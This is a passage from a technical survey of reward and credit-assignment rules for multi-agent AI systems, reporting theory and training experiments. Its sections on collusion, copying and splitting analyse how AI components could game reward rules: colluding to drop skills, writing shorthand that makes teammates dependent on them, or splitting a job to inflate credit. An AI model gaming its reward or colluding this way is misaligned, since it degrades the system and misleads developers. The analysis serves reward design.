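Learning components also tend to vary their actions and may never settle on one combination. Some of the guarantees still apply if the components have no regret, meaning that over time none of them could have earned noticeably more by always taking one fixed action. Marden and Roughgarden show that the guarantee of one half for equal sharing holds for such components when each chooses one task. *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden, 2019) extends exact guarantees to them for a broad class of games, including ones where the rewards don't add up to the system's value. There is no proof that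 large neural networks trained by policy gradients have no regret, so these results are only a rough guide to how they will behave.

Components can also escape some bad equilibria if the developer changes several of them together. In the two-worker example, moving both workers from the shared task to their private tasks raises the total from 4 to 5. *Collaborative Coalitions in Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) studies how the guarantees depend on the size of the groups that can move together. If the whole team can move at once and maximises the system's value, it reaches the optimum.

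### Holmström and the cost of effort

So far, components have not been charged for their actions. But a language model uses more computing power to write a longer report, and a developer may charge each component for the tokens it uses. Whether rewards should add up to the system's value then matters more.

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) gives the classic result in economics. Each team member chooses how hard to work and dislikes working harder. Nobody can observe anyone else's effort, so pay can depend only on the team's total output. If the members' pay always adds up to that output, no payment rule makes the best levels of effort an equilibrium.

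The reason is that, at the best level of effort, a little more effort costs a member exactly as much as it adds to the output. For the member to choose this level, its pay must rise by 1 whenever the output rises by 1. This can't hold for every member if their pay adds up to the output, because their total pay then rises by only 1. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) notes that this argument covers only payment rules that change smoothly with output, and gives a longer proof for all the others.

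Suppose two components each choose an effort $a_i$ at a cost of $a_i^2/2$, and the output is $a_1+a_2$. The best effort is 1 each, which produces an output of 2 at a total cost of 1, for a net value of 1. If they split the output equally, each gets only half of what its extra effort adds, so it chooses an effort of 1/2. The output falls to 1 and the net value to 0.75.

The members can do better if some of the output goes to nobody on the team. Border describes a scheme that gives each member a fixed bonus if the output reaches the best level and nothing otherwise. With a bonus of 0.9, each component in the example gains by making an effort that costs it 0.5, as long as the other does its part. But if one makes no effort, the other would need effort costing 2 to earn the bonus, so both doing nothing is also an equilibrium. Holmstrom saw the benefit of withholding output as a reason to have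 an owner who is separate from the workers and can run a scheme in which the payments don't add up to the output.

An AI developer is already in this position. If each component's reward is its leave-one-out reward minus the cost of its own tokens, any change in its behaviour changes its reward by exactly as much as it changes the system's value minus total costs. The best use of tokens is then an equilibrium. Giving each component the full shared reward minus its own costs has the same effect. But if a developer divides the score equally among four components and charges each one for its own tokens, a component will spend an extra token only if that token adds at least four times its cost to the score.

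Holmström's theorem doesn't always rule out Shapley rewards, because they use more information than the total output. In the example with two components, each component's Shapley reward is its own $a_i$, so the rewards add up to the total output and lead to the best effort. The problem returns when components need each other. Suppose a searcher and a writer produce 1 together and nothing alone, and the searcher could spend tokens costing 0.3 to raise the value to 1.5. The searcher's Shapley reward would rise by only 0.25, so it wouldn't spend the tokens, although the system would gain 0.2 after costs. With a leave-one-out reward, the searcher would spend them, because its reward would rise by 0.5.

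### Payments from a fixed budget

Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Compensation Design*, studied a firm with a fixed budget $B$ whose suppliers decide whether to take part. Each supplier knows its own costs, but the firm doesn't. They assumed that suppliers are redundant, and compared two ways of paying a group $S$ that takes part:

$$\text{leave-one-out: }\;B\,\frac{v(S)-v(S\setminus\{i\})}{v(S)}\qquad\text{Shapley: }\;B\,\frac{\phi_i(S)}{v(S)}.$$

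The leave-one-out version always has an equilibrium if every supplier's cost is below the budget. If no supplier's cost is more than a tenth of the budget, every equilibrium gives the firm at least 47 percent of the value it could have bought if it had known all the costs. As the largest cost becomes small compared with the budget, this guarantee rises to half. No fixed payment rule that ignores costs can guarantee more than half.

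In the either-suffices game, a supplier taking part alone would get the whole budget, while a second would add nothing and get nothing. Only one supplier therefore takes part, which gives the firm the full value but no backup.

The Shapley version sometimes has no equilibrium, even when every cost is small, so suppliers who respond to one another could keep joining and leaving forever. This is surprising because ordinary Shapley rewards always have a potential. These payments differ because they divide by $v(S)$, which changes with every supplier that joins. For suppliers with no regret, though, Anagnostides and colleagues prove the same guarantee of about half for both versions. Finding an equilibrium under the leave-one-out version may take an exponential number of steps.

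### Which rules always have an equilibrium

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues asked which reward rules guarantee an equilibrium whatever tasks and actions the components can choose from. They considered systems whose value is a sum over tasks, with each task's rewards depending only on who chose it. If the rewards must add up to the value, the only rules that guarantee an equilibrium are generalized weighted Shapley values. These are like the Shapley value but can give some components larger shares or priority over others. With weights of 3 and 1, for example, the components in the both-needed game would get 0.75 and 0.25.

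The theorem implies that nucleolus rewards, which are core-based, leave some teams with no equilibrium. In the specialist-and-duplicates game, the nucleolus gives the specialist and a single helper 1/2 each, which requires equal weights. When the second helper joins, equal weights would give the specialist 2/3, but the nucleolus gives it 1, so no set of weights fits both cases.

Dropping the requirement that rewards add up allows more rules, but every rule that guarantees an equilibrium is still a generalized weighted Shapley value for some set of task values, which may differ from the real ones. Each is also a weighted leave-one-out reward for another set. For instance, ordinary Shapley rewards are leave-one-out rewards calculated from the Shapley potential instead of the system's value. For the task worth 1 with one worker and 4 with two, the potential is 1 with one worker and 1 + 4/2 =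 3 with two. The leave-one-out reward calculated from the potential gives each of the two workers 3 − 1 = 2, which is the Shapley reward.

Gopalakrishnan's 2013 thesis, *Characterizing distribution rules for cost sharing games*, describes the choice between the Shapley and leave-one-out forms as a trade-off. The Shapley form makes it easier to control how closely the rewards add up to the system's value, while the leave-one-out form is easier to compute. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that developers who design their own agents can get better performance from rewards that don't add up to that value. Gairing's rule supports this argument for covering problems. But for complementary components, equal sharing adds up exactly and still has the best possible price of anarchy.

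## Collusion, copying and splitting

Leave-one-out rewards give the right incentives to a component that changes its behaviour alone. But components that change together can raise their rewards while making the system worse, because each can lower the score that the developer subtracts when calculating the others' rewards.

### What a group can change

Component $i$'s difference reward is the system's score $G(a)$ minus a term $D_i(a_{-i})$ that depends only on the other components' actions. For a group $K$, the rewards add up to

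$$\sum_{i\in K}r_i=|K|\,G(a)-\sum_{i\in K}D_i(a_{-i}).$$

A member of $K$ has no influence on its own $D_i$, but it's one of the "others" in every other member's. If the group switches to a new joint action, its total reward changes by

$$|K|\,\Delta G-\sum_{i\in K}\Delta D_i.$$

The group therefore gains whenever the subtracted scores fall by more, on average, than the system's score does.

Suppose a task takes two skills, and two components each have both. The system scores 1 with both components or with either one alone, so each component's leave-one-out reward is 1 − 1 = 0. Now one component drops the first skill and the other drops the second. Each is useless alone, and passing the work between them causes some errors, so together they score 0.9. Each component's reward rises to 0.9 − 0 = 0.9, because the system's score fell by only 0.1 while the score without that component fell from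 1 to 0.

Under Shapley, the two components' rewards fall from 0.5 to 0.45 each. Any budget-balanced rule has this advantage, because the whole team can't increase its total reward by lowering the system's value. A smaller group can still gain at the expense of the other components.

### Moving first

The table shows both components' leave-one-out rewards, with component 1's first.

| | Component 2 keeps both skills | Component 2 drops one skill |
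|---|---|---|
| Component 1 keeps both skills | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Component 1 drops the other skill | (0, 1) | (0.9, 0.9) |

If component 1 drops a skill first, its own reward stays at 0 and component 2's rises to 1. If component 2 then also drops a skill, its reward falls to 0.9, so it has no incentive to follow. Even if both have dropped a skill, either can raise its reward from 0.9 to 1 by relearning it. The profitable arrangement therefore isn't an equilibrium, and keeping both components in it would take an agreement or some other force that moves both.

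However, the protection is weaker than it looks, because component 1 earns 0 whether or not it keeps its second skill, so nothing stops it from losing that skill by chance. After that, only a difference of 0.1 keeps component 2 from losing the other skill.

The protection also depends on how training uses the rewards. In ordinary policy gradient training, each component's reward adjusts only that component's own choices, so the subtracted term cancels on average, as shown earlier. This is still true if the components are copies of one language model with shared weights, but not if the developer adds up the leave-one-out rewards and trains or selects whole teams on the total. In the table, the good team has a total of 0 and the colluding team has 1.8. An evolutionary method that ranked teams by this total would favor collusion, and a developer who kept the training run with the highest total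 would select a colluding team. Ranking teams by the system's score avoids the problem.

The calculation in this example shows that the group can gain, but not that components would learn to do so during training.

### Making teammates dependent

When a task takes several steps, a component may be able to raise its own reward without colluding with another component. Suppose a planner writes notes in the first round and helps the team use them in the second. The developer measures the planner's contribution by removing the planner from the second round only. If the notes are in plain language, the team scores 1 with the planner and 0.8 without it, so the planner earns 0.2. If the notes are in a shorthand that only the planner can read, the team makes more mistakes and scores 0.9 with the planner, but it scores 0 without it, so the planner earns 0.9.

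The subtracted score depends on what the planner did earlier, so the reward is no longer factored. The same flaw denied the agent that opened a door credit for its lasting help, and here it rewards the planner for lasting damage. The developer can fix this by rerunning the whole task without the planner. If the team scores 0.7 in that rerun, the planner earns 0.3 for plain notes and 0.2 for shorthand.

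A component can also influence its teammates across many runs, because they learn from working with it. If a searcher always hands over a finished answer, the writer may never learn to manage with less. Reruns without the searcher will then produce worse results, which will raise the searcher's reward. An ordinary training update doesn't encourage this, since it compares actions within the current run, but an outside supplier might seek the advantage. In the either-suffices game, it could work without reward until its rival withdrew and then collect the full value of 1.

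### False reports by groups

Economists studied the same weakness in Groves payments, the family that includes Clarke payments and therefore leave-one-out rewards. Green and Laffont (1979), in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, proved that no mechanism that always picks the best decision can make honesty the best policy for every group. They also proved that no such mechanism can make honesty the best policy both for individuals and for all groups of one chosen size, whatever size above one the designer chooses.

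A single participant standing in for a group of $n$ would have to receive the outsiders' reported value once. When the organiser pays the $n$ members separately, the group receives that value $n$ times. The subtracted amounts would have to cancel the excess, but they can't, because each must be calculated without one member's report.

In one of Green and Laffont's examples, three people report what a project is worth to them. Its true value is −3 to the first and 1 to each of the others, for a total of −1, so the organiser should reject it. If the second and third both claim 3, the reported total is 3 and the project goes ahead. Neither of them pays anything, because removing just one of their claims would leave a total of 0, which is still enough for approval. They gain 1 each, and the first person loses 3. The plan carries some risk, because if the first person had reported −5, the other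 two would each have paid 2 for something worth 1 to them.

Green and Laffont found that as the population grows, the chance that a small group can gain a worthwhile amount per member by colluding goes to zero. "Small" here means smaller than about the sixth root of the population, which is 10 people out of a million. For a team of 50 components, the sixth root is less than 2, so the result doesn't rule out worthwhile gains from collusion even between two components.

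Bidders who should lose an auction can also collude to win it. Ausubel and Milgrom's *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* describes a sale of two radio licences with Clarke payments. One bidder would pay $2 billion for the pair and nothing for a single licence. Two others would each pay $0.5 billion for one licence, so the first bidder should win. If the other two each bid $2 billion instead, they win one licence each and both pay nothing, like the winners in the earlier licence example. The licences then go to bidders who value them at $1 billion in total, half their value to the first bidder.

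Ausubel and Milgrom prove that losing bidders can't profit in this way if the goods are substitutes for every bidder. The losers can profit in some cases if a bidder's possible values violate this condition and bidders may also have values that add up across goods. The theorem doesn't cover deals that include a winner. In the earlier example of two agents who want the same hour of computing time, A values it at 5 and pays 3 because B values it at 3. If B reports 0, A pays nothing and can share the saving with B. The hour still goes to A, who values it more, so only the organiser loses.

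### Posted prices

Ruling out all such deals leaves the designer few mechanisms to choose from. Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, considered participants who each either get something or don't, and who each have one private value for it. They required that no pair could raise its combined gain by lying, even if one member could compensate the other. Only posted prices meet this requirement. Each participant gets a take-it-or-leave-it price that nobody's report can change. Posted prices also resist collusion by groups of any size.

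The proof divides a large lie into many small ones. If a participant misstates its value slightly, it loses at most the size of the lie times the resulting change in its chance of winning. Its partner can't gain more than that, or the pair would profit from the lie. If a large lie is split into $k$ equal steps, the sum of these limits shrinks in proportion to $1/k$. Since $k$ can be as large as we like, the partner's gain must be zero. One participant's report therefore can't affect how the mechanism treats another.

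For an AI system, the closest equivalent would be a fixed reward for each correct figure a searcher supplies, regardless of what its teammates could have done. Leave-one-out, Shapley and core rewards, by contrast, all depend on what the teammates could have done. With a fixed reward, two searchers that found the same figure would also each receive the full amount.

Posted prices can greatly reduce a seller's revenue. Suppose a seller with unlimited copies of a digital product knows only that each buyer's value lies between 1 and 1,000. Goldberg and Hartline show that no posted-price scheme can guarantee more than about a seventh of what the best single price would have earned.

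A weaker standard, called group strategyproofness, allows many more mechanisms. It requires only that a lie helping one member of a group hurt another. Goldberg and Hartline think this is too weak, and give the example of 100 people who can share a cost of $100. The first person values the result at $0.99, the next 98 at $1 each, and the last at $100. The mechanism offers everyone an equal share of the cost, which is $1. The first person declines, which pushes the others' shares just above $1, so everyone drops out except the last, who pays $100 and gains nothing. If the first person claims a value of $1, everybody pays $1, so the first loses a cent and the last gains $99. The lie hurts a member of the group, as the standard requires, but the last person could pay the first two cents and both would be better off than if the first had told the truth.

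Goldberg and Hartline's compromise sets prices from a rough, randomised estimate of the bids, which a few participants are unlikely to be able to shift. This works when there are many participants, so again it is little help to a team of five. Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick (2024), in *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices*, loosened the standard differently for the fees that users pay to have transactions processed. They counted only collusion in which the members have no reason to cheat one another. With a single bidder, the mechanisms that resist it are still posted prices, provided the price isn't too high.

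People who are paid this way have colluded. Goldberg and Hartline cite case studies in which collusion significantly affected auctions of Treasury securities and of radio spectrum. Those bidders could discuss a plan, or at least signal one, and they understood what they stood to gain. Separately trained components that learn only from their own rewards have no comparable way to agree on a plan, so the auction cases are much better evidence about outside suppliers than about components in training.

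### Cartels under Shapley

Budget balance stops the whole team from colluding against the developer, but it doesn't stop some components from colluding against others. In the specialist-and-duplicates game, the two helpers could agree that neither will work unless both are present. The full system still produces 1, but all three components are now indispensable, so the helpers' combined Shapley reward doubles from 1/3 to 2/3.

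The helpers can gain even more under core rewards. Before the agreement, the core contains only one division, which gives the helpers nothing. Afterwards, every division without negative shares is in the core, and the nucleolus gives each component 1/3. Under leave-one-out, the rewards go from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), so each helper gains 1 and the specialist loses nothing.

As in the example with two skills, a helper loses by being the first to refuse to work without the other. If only one refuses, it adds nothing to any group, so its Shapley reward falls from 1/6 to 0 and the other helper's rises to 1/2.

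Game theorists call this an exclusive collusion, because each member can keep the others' resources out. In an inclusive collusion, each member can bring the others' resources in, so a group that contains one member can use them all. If all three components are needed and two of them make such an agreement, either one can now stand in for both. This creates the specialist-and-duplicates game with the third component as the specialist, and the pair's combined Shapley reward falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Haller (1994), in *Collusion Properties of Values*, found that two voters who make this kind of agreement also lose power, as measured by the Shapley value, when a decision needs a large enough majority.

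Haller also found that neither this agreement nor one in which a player acts as the other's proxy ever changes the pair's combined Banzhaf value. The Banzhaf value is the plain average of a component's marginal contributions to all groups of the others:

$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

It also resists the helpers' cartel. In the specialist-and-duplicates game, each helper adds 1 to one of the four groups it could join, so it gets 1/4. After the cartel forms, each helper still adds 1 to just one group, the one with both other components, so the pair's total stays at 1/2.

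The Banzhaf value gives up budget balance to achieve this. Its rewards in that game sum to 5/4 before the agreement and 3/4 afterwards, although the system produces a value of 1 both times. It is also a poor learning signal for a large team. With ten components, a component's contribution to the full system has a weight of 1/512, compared with 1/10 under Shapley. Training on the Banzhaf value would therefore optimize a component even less for the team that the developer actually uses.

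Every other rule faces the same trade-off. *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks* (van den Brink, 2012) proves that no rule can combine budget balance, neutrality to collusion and zero reward for components that add nothing. *Inclusive Collusion Neutrality on Networks* (Cho and Ju, 2016) gives a short proof for inclusive collusion that can be followed with three components.

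Suppose a rule has all three properties, and consider three games. In the first, components 1 and 2 are needed and 3 is idle. In the second, 1 and 3 are needed and 2 is idle. In the third, all three are needed. If components 2 and 3 form an inclusive collusion, all three games become the same game, in which component 1 and at least one of the others are needed. Neutrality then implies that 2 and 3 had the same combined reward in each original game, so component 1 gets the same reward in the first two games. The same argument applies to components 2 and 3, so a component in a needed pair gets the same reward whichever partner it has. The rewards of each pair sum to 1, so each reward is 1/2.

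In the game where all three components are needed, components 2 and 3 must get 1/2 between them, and so must every other pair. The three pairs' rewards sum to 3/2, which counts each component twice, so the total reward is 3/4. This contradicts budget balance, which requires a total of 1.

The contradiction disappears if components can collude only along the links of a network without loops. Cho and Ju show that a developer can then choose one component as the root and give each component the value of its branch minus the values of the smaller branches below it. If each helper in the specialist-and-duplicates game is linked only to the specialist, the specialist gets 1 and the helpers get 0. But this assumes that the helpers can't collude without the specialist, and that collusion was the original danger.

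### Copying

One owner can create redundancy deliberately by entering the same component twice. *A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2018) raised this problem for sellers of training data. In the either-suffices game, two sellers with identical data each get a Shapley reward of 1/2. If seller A enters a copy, each of the three identical items gets 1/3, so A's total rises to 2/3 and B's reward falls to 1/3. With $m$ identical entries, A would get $m/(m+1)$. Under leave-one-out, everyone gets 0 with or without the copy, so A gains nothing by copying. The paper still rejects leave-one-out because it pays nothing for data that may be very valuable.

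Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020) proved in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* that this pattern holds whenever components are redundant and a copy adds nothing to a group that already has the original. Each extra copy raises the owner's total Shapley reward or leaves it the same, and the total approaches what the component would produce alone. Under leave-one-out and Banzhaf rewards, copying never increases the owner's total.

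The following table uses an example from their paper, in which a component adds 3 by itself, 2 on average when it joins one other component, and 1 when it joins both others.

| Copies added | Owner's leave-one-out total | Owner's Shapley total | Owner's Banzhaf total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Very many | 0 | close to 3 | close to 0 |

A copy can add value only to a group that doesn't already contain the component. As copies multiply, one of them is more likely to arrive early, when few other components are present and a redundant component adds most, and this raises the owner's Shapley reward. Rules that put more weight on large groups are harder to exploit. Making small changes to the copies doesn't help the owner much either. Han and colleagues show that if every altered copy adds at most $\varepsilon$ to a group that already contains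 another, altering $k+1$ entries gains the owner at most $(k+1)\varepsilon$ more than exact copies would.

Agarwal and colleagues keep the Shapley value but reduce a seller's payment when its data resemble other data on sale. Suppose an entry's reward is cut by a factor of $e\approx 2.72$ for each other identical entry. The two sellers then start with 0.18 each. If A adds a copy, A's total falls to 0.09, so A loses by copying. But B's reward also falls, to 0.045, although B did nothing. *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments* (2019) avoids such penalties by redefining the value of a group in a market where the participants train together.

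Han and colleagues also constructed a "Robust Shapley value" that gives less weight to small groups. In the either-suffices game, if A makes one copy of itself, A's total falls from 1/2 to 1/3 and B's falls from 1/2 to 1/6. Under the Banzhaf value, A's total stays at 1/2 and B's falls to 1/4. B loses more than A in both cases, so an owner who wants to drive out a rival might still make the copy.

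Copying a component harms others most when that component was unique. If B's component alone produces 1, B's leave-one-out reward is 1. An entrant that copies it earns nothing but reduces B's reward to 0. The entrant could then ask B for money to withdraw, and B would gain by paying anything less than 1. Under Shapley, the entrant profits without such a deal, because it takes half of B's reward.

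### Splitting

Splitting is the opposite manipulation. Suppose an owner in the both-needed game divides its component into two parts and the system needs both, so there are now three indispensable components. The owner's total rises from 1 to 2 under leave-one-out, where each component gets 1, and from 1/2 to 2/3 under Shapley, where each gets 1/3. If it made $k$ necessary parts, the owner would collect $k$ under leave-one-out and $k/(k+1)$ under Shapley.

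The next table compares the three manipulations. The nucleolus gives the same totals as Shapley in all of them.

| Manipulation | Whose total | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two duplicates each drop a skill | The pair's | 0 → 1.8 | 1 → 0.9 | 1 → 0.9 |
| Copy a redundant component | The owner's | 0 → 0 | 1/2 → 2/3 | 1/2 → 1/2 |
| Split a necessary component | The owner's | 1 → 2 | 1/2 → 2/3 | 1/2 → 1/2 |

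Computer scientists know the splitting problem from path auctions, in which a buyer purchases the cheapest route across a network. Suppose the cheapest route costs 3 and the next, which shares no links with it, costs 5. A Clarke payment gives the owner of each link on the cheapest route the link's cost plus 2, because the buyer would have to spend 2 more without that link. If a link costs 1, its owner receives 3 and makes a profit of 2. If the owner registers it as two consecutive links that cost 0.5 each, the owner receives 2.5 for each, and the total profit doubles to 4.

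A single bidder can gain in a similar way by using false names. In a variant of Ausubel and Milgrom's licence auction, the two colluding bidders are replaced by one who values a single licence at $0.5 billion and the pair at $1 billion. This bidder would lose if it bid honestly, but if it enters under two names that each bid $2 billion for one licence, it wins both and pays nothing.

The same incentive discourages useful mergers. Suppose the owners of the two components in the both-needed game could combine them into a better one worth $1+X$. Under leave-one-out they earn 2 in total if they stay separate and $1+X$ if they merge, so they would merge only if the improvement were worth more than 1. Ausubel and Milgrom give a version with licences in which two firms refuse any merger that adds less than $2 billion.

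All of this depends on whether the components are complementary or redundant. If the developer treated everything one owner controls, $K$, as a single component, the owner would get $v(N)-v(N\setminus K)$. If the developer rewards the parts separately, the owner gets the sum of their leave-one-out rewards, and so gains nothing by splitting if that sum is no larger. This is the condition given earlier for leave-one-out rewards to be in the core when the trainer is also a player. It always holds for redundant components. For complementary ones, the sum is at least as large, so splitting either benefits the owner or makes no difference.

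The comparison also suggests a remedy: paying each owner for everything it controls as one unit. The copier in the either-suffices game would still get 0, and the owner who split a necessary component would get 1. Green and Laffont make the same point about collusion, noting that an organiser who knows which groups have formed can treat each as a single participant. The pair that dropped half its skills would then see its total reward fall from 1 to 0.9, so it would have no reason to drop them.

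A company that trains all its own components knows which ones it has, so false names aren't a concern. But splitting can still occur if a planner decides how many searchers to create and is credited with the sum of their leave-one-out rewards. If one searcher does a whole job worth 1, the planner earns 1. If four searchers each do an indispensable quarter of the job, removing any one of them loses the full value, so the planner earns 4. The planner therefore gains by splitting the job even if the extra handovers make the answer somewhat worse. Crediting the planner with the system's score instead removes this incentive.

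### Paying outside model builders

Three live schemes pay independent developers for what their models add, and each handles copies differently.

Numerai, a hedge fund, combines stock predictions from outside data scientists into a Meta Model. The data scientists stake cryptocurrency on their models, and a larger stake gives a model more weight. To calculate Meta Model Contribution, Numerai removes the part of a model's predictions that the Meta Model already contains and measures how well the rest matches later stock returns. A model identical to the Meta Model therefore scores 0. If a model and the Meta Model each have a correlation of 0.02 with returns and a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the contribution is roughly 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01.

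This is a marginal version of leave-one-out, since it measures the effect of giving the model slightly more weight. False names are easy to create, but each one earns in proportion to the money staked on it, so an owner who splits one stake across ten identical models earns no more than with a single model. A group could try to make its members' contributions look larger by weakening the Meta Model, but it would have to stake money on bad predictions, and Numerai destroys part of a stake when its score is negative.

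Gauntlet runs on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens. Strangers train one language model together by submitting updates to its weights, and Gauntlet's designers report using the scheme to train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. Gauntlet tests how much each update improves the current model when applied by itself, so two updates that help only in combination would score nothing. The test measures what a component adds to a starting point, not to the finished team. In the either-suffices game, both components would score 1, so without safeguards the test would pay for every copy. Gauntlet therefore assigns participants different training data and checks whether each update helps more on its assigned data than on other data, which a copied update generally wouldn't.

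Allora pays some participants to predict a quantity such as a price, and others to forecast how accurate those predictions will be. A one-out score compares the network's error with and without a participant. Forecasters do much the same job, so the presence of others can hide a forecaster's contribution in this score. Allora therefore also gives each forecaster a one-in score, which measures how much the network improves when that forecaster joins a network that has no others.

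With two components, an equal mixture of one-out and one-in scores is exactly the Shapley reward:

$$\tfrac12\bigl[v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})\bigr]+\tfrac12\,v(\{i\}).$$

With more components, the mixture leaves out all groups of intermediate size. It also rewards copying again. If the one-in score had a fixed weight $w$, an owner with $k$ perfect copies of a forecaster worth 1 alone would collect $kw$, so the weight has to fall as forecasters join. But with a lower weight, honest forecasters who duplicate one another's work earn close to nothing, which is the problem the one-in score was meant to solve.

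## What happened when teams were trained on these rewards

Any other training reward has to beat the shared reward, which needs no reruns and doesn't require the developer to decide what it means for a component to be absent. As shown earlier, a leave-one-out reward gives the same average update as the shared reward if the component can't influence the subtracted score. The leave-one-out reward can then improve on the shared reward only by reducing noise, and Ben-Gal and Tong treat it as an empirical question whether even a well-chosen baseline does so in practice.

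Reruns also use computing power that could go to more training runs. In a team of four, leave-one-out takes five runs of the system for every run it scores, and exact Shapley takes 15. If every run takes the same amount of compute, a budget of 60 runs yields 60 scored runs with a shared reward, 12 with leave-one-out and 4 with Shapley. Leave-one-out therefore has to cut the variance of each update to less than a fifth of the shared reward's to outperform it. The difference in scored runs is usually smaller than this, because reduced teams use less compute and some counterfactuals repeat only part of a run.

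### Eight firefighting agents

The clearest test of leave-one-out training used FLARE, Moghaddasi's simulation of a wildfire on a 64-by-64 grid that four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft try to contain. FLARE can compute exact counterfactuals with little computation by returning to any moment and replaying it with the same random spread of fire. An agent's difference reward is the amount of burning that its water or firebreak prevented, which FLARE calculates by replaying one step without that treatment.

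Moghaddasi trained teams on four signals, using the same learning algorithm, the same number of training steps and eight random seeds for each. The signals were the shared reward, the difference reward, a local reward for treating cells on or next to the fire, and credit from a critic like COMA's. The table shows the burn score, which measures how long the map's cells burned, so lower is better.

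| Training signal | Main rules | Two rules changed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 26.6% | 21.2% |
| Local reward | 24.7% | 17.5% |
| Difference reward | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| COMA-style critic | 27.0% | not reported |

The changed rules made ground crews carry and refill their water, and let firebreaks start from burned ground. Under both sets of rules, the difference reward beat the shared reward for every seed. Under the main rules, the improvement was 5.8 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 3.7 to 7.7. The difference reward used extra simulation, but the replays need only the fire model, not the agents' neural networks.

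When two agents treat the same cell, the local reward gives each of them full credit, while the difference reward gives neither any credit if their treatments are identical. Withholding credit for duplicate treatments evidently didn't stop the team from improving, though Moghaddasi didn't measure how often the agents overlapped.

Less noise may be only part of the explanation. Difference rewards also favour immediate results, which may suit these fires. Each replay covers a single step, so an agent that clears a firebreak gets no credit for the fire it blocks later, much like the agent that opened a door. The learning algorithm adds up an agent's later rewards, so an agent is still rewarded for moving towards a fire if it then puts some of it out. But the average update is no longer the one a shared reward would give. On a fire that Moghaddasi had chosen in advance, ground crews trained on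 difference rewards favoured attacking the flames directly with water.

In the four training runs that Moghaddasi checked, the critics explained more than 90 percent of the variation in the team's future score. But the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 42 times as large as the credit Moghaddasi measured by replaying each action to the end of the fire. The size of this error alone can't explain the poor training results, because the algorithm rescales credit before using it. A more serious fault is that each critic ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, as it had before training.

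Half of the teams trained on the critic's credit also stopped learning because their action scores had passed a limit in the software. Removing the limit didn't help. The retrained teams scored 27.3 percent, compared with 26.6 percent for teams trained on the shared reward.

### A Thinker and a Solver

Results for language models are less clear. Li and colleagues rewarded their Thinker with the team's score minus the score the Solver got alone, using GRPO, a training method that compares several runs on the same question. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, all four models they tried were more accurate than under a shared reward.

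| Model | Shared reward | Leave-one-out for the Thinker |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.8% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.4% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.0% | 79.4% |

One percentage point is five problems, and chance alone can easily move a score near 75 percent by two points. Across all the test sets, the leave-one-out version scored higher in 13 of 18 comparisons. With a different training method, GSPO, it scored higher in 7, lower in 5 and the same in 3. One of the five lower scores was on MATH500, where a team of OLMo 3 models fell from 87.0 to 84.4 percent.

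The leave-one-out teams also used more computing power, because the Solver's solo attempts were added to the normal runs. The comparison changed both agents' rewards, too. The Solver has no leave-one-out reward, so Li and colleagues gave it a mixture of the team's score and its own solo score. Any gain could come from that mixture rather than from the Thinker's reward.

Modest gains are roughly what the earlier variance calculation would predict, because GRPO already subtracts an average over several runs.

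### A planner and its workers

*Who Deserves the Reward?* reports larger gains from SHARP, a method unrelated to the pruning method of the same name described earlier. One language model acts as a planner and several workers, and each role's reward combines the shared score, a marginal credit and a score for valid tool calls. A worker's marginal credit is the masking-based leave-one-out difference described earlier. The planner's is a multiple of its workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as zero.

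This planner credit discourages the planner from sending backup searchers. If it sends two searchers and both return the figure needed for the answer, masking either one changes nothing, so neither the searchers nor the planner gets any marginal credit. If it had sent only one, that searcher would have received a credit of 1 and the planner would have received a share of it.

SHARP averaged 32.56 on four benchmarks of research questions. The best alternative, MATPO, which trains a planner and workers on a shared reward, averaged 30.81. More than half of the difference came from MuSiQue, whose questions each require several linked facts. On FRAMES, another benchmark, the scores were almost equal, at 37.29 and 37.10.

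The effect of marginal credit is easiest to see on MuSiQue, where the full method scored 50.76. It scored 47.60 without the workers' marginal credit and 48.00 without the planner's. The reported score without either is 47.00, which is also exactly MATPO's score. If both scores come from the same model, that model also lacked the reward for valid tool calls, so the improvement can't be attributed to marginal credit alone.

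Training also reduced the share of worker calls that lowered the team's score, from 5.48 to 4.40 percent, and raised the share that helped, from 11.03 to 12.96 percent. Some improvement is expected, because these measures use the same marginal credit that the method trains on. Masking any one of the other 83 percent of calls left the score unchanged. Some of those workers probably contributed nothing, and others may have duplicated a teammate's useful work, but the leave-one-out score is zero in both cases.

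### Replacing a message instead of an agent

A developer can also keep every agent and test whether a different message would have led to a better result. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Trace Is the State* with a method called C3. It samples several alternative messages from one agent at the same point in a run and lets the rest of the team continue from each. A message's credit is its average final score minus the average for the other alternatives. If four plans lead to average scores of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the first gets 1 − 0.33 = 0.67 and the last gets 0 − 0.67 = −0.67.

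The subtracted average, which the paper calls a leave-one-out baseline, leaves out one message while keeping the agent present. C3 is closer to the aristocrat utility, except that it runs the alternatives instead of predicting their value. This works because the written record contains everything an agent reads, so the developer can restore the record and change one message. The guarantee fails if an agent depends on something outside the record, such as a live website.

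The main experiment trained a Reasoner, which writes a plan, and an Actor, which solves the problem. It compared C3 with MAPPO, which uses a critic, and MAGRPO, which gives both agents one score for the whole run. Each method generated eight final answers per question. C3 generated four solutions from each of two plans, so it needed 10 messages, while the other methods needed 16.

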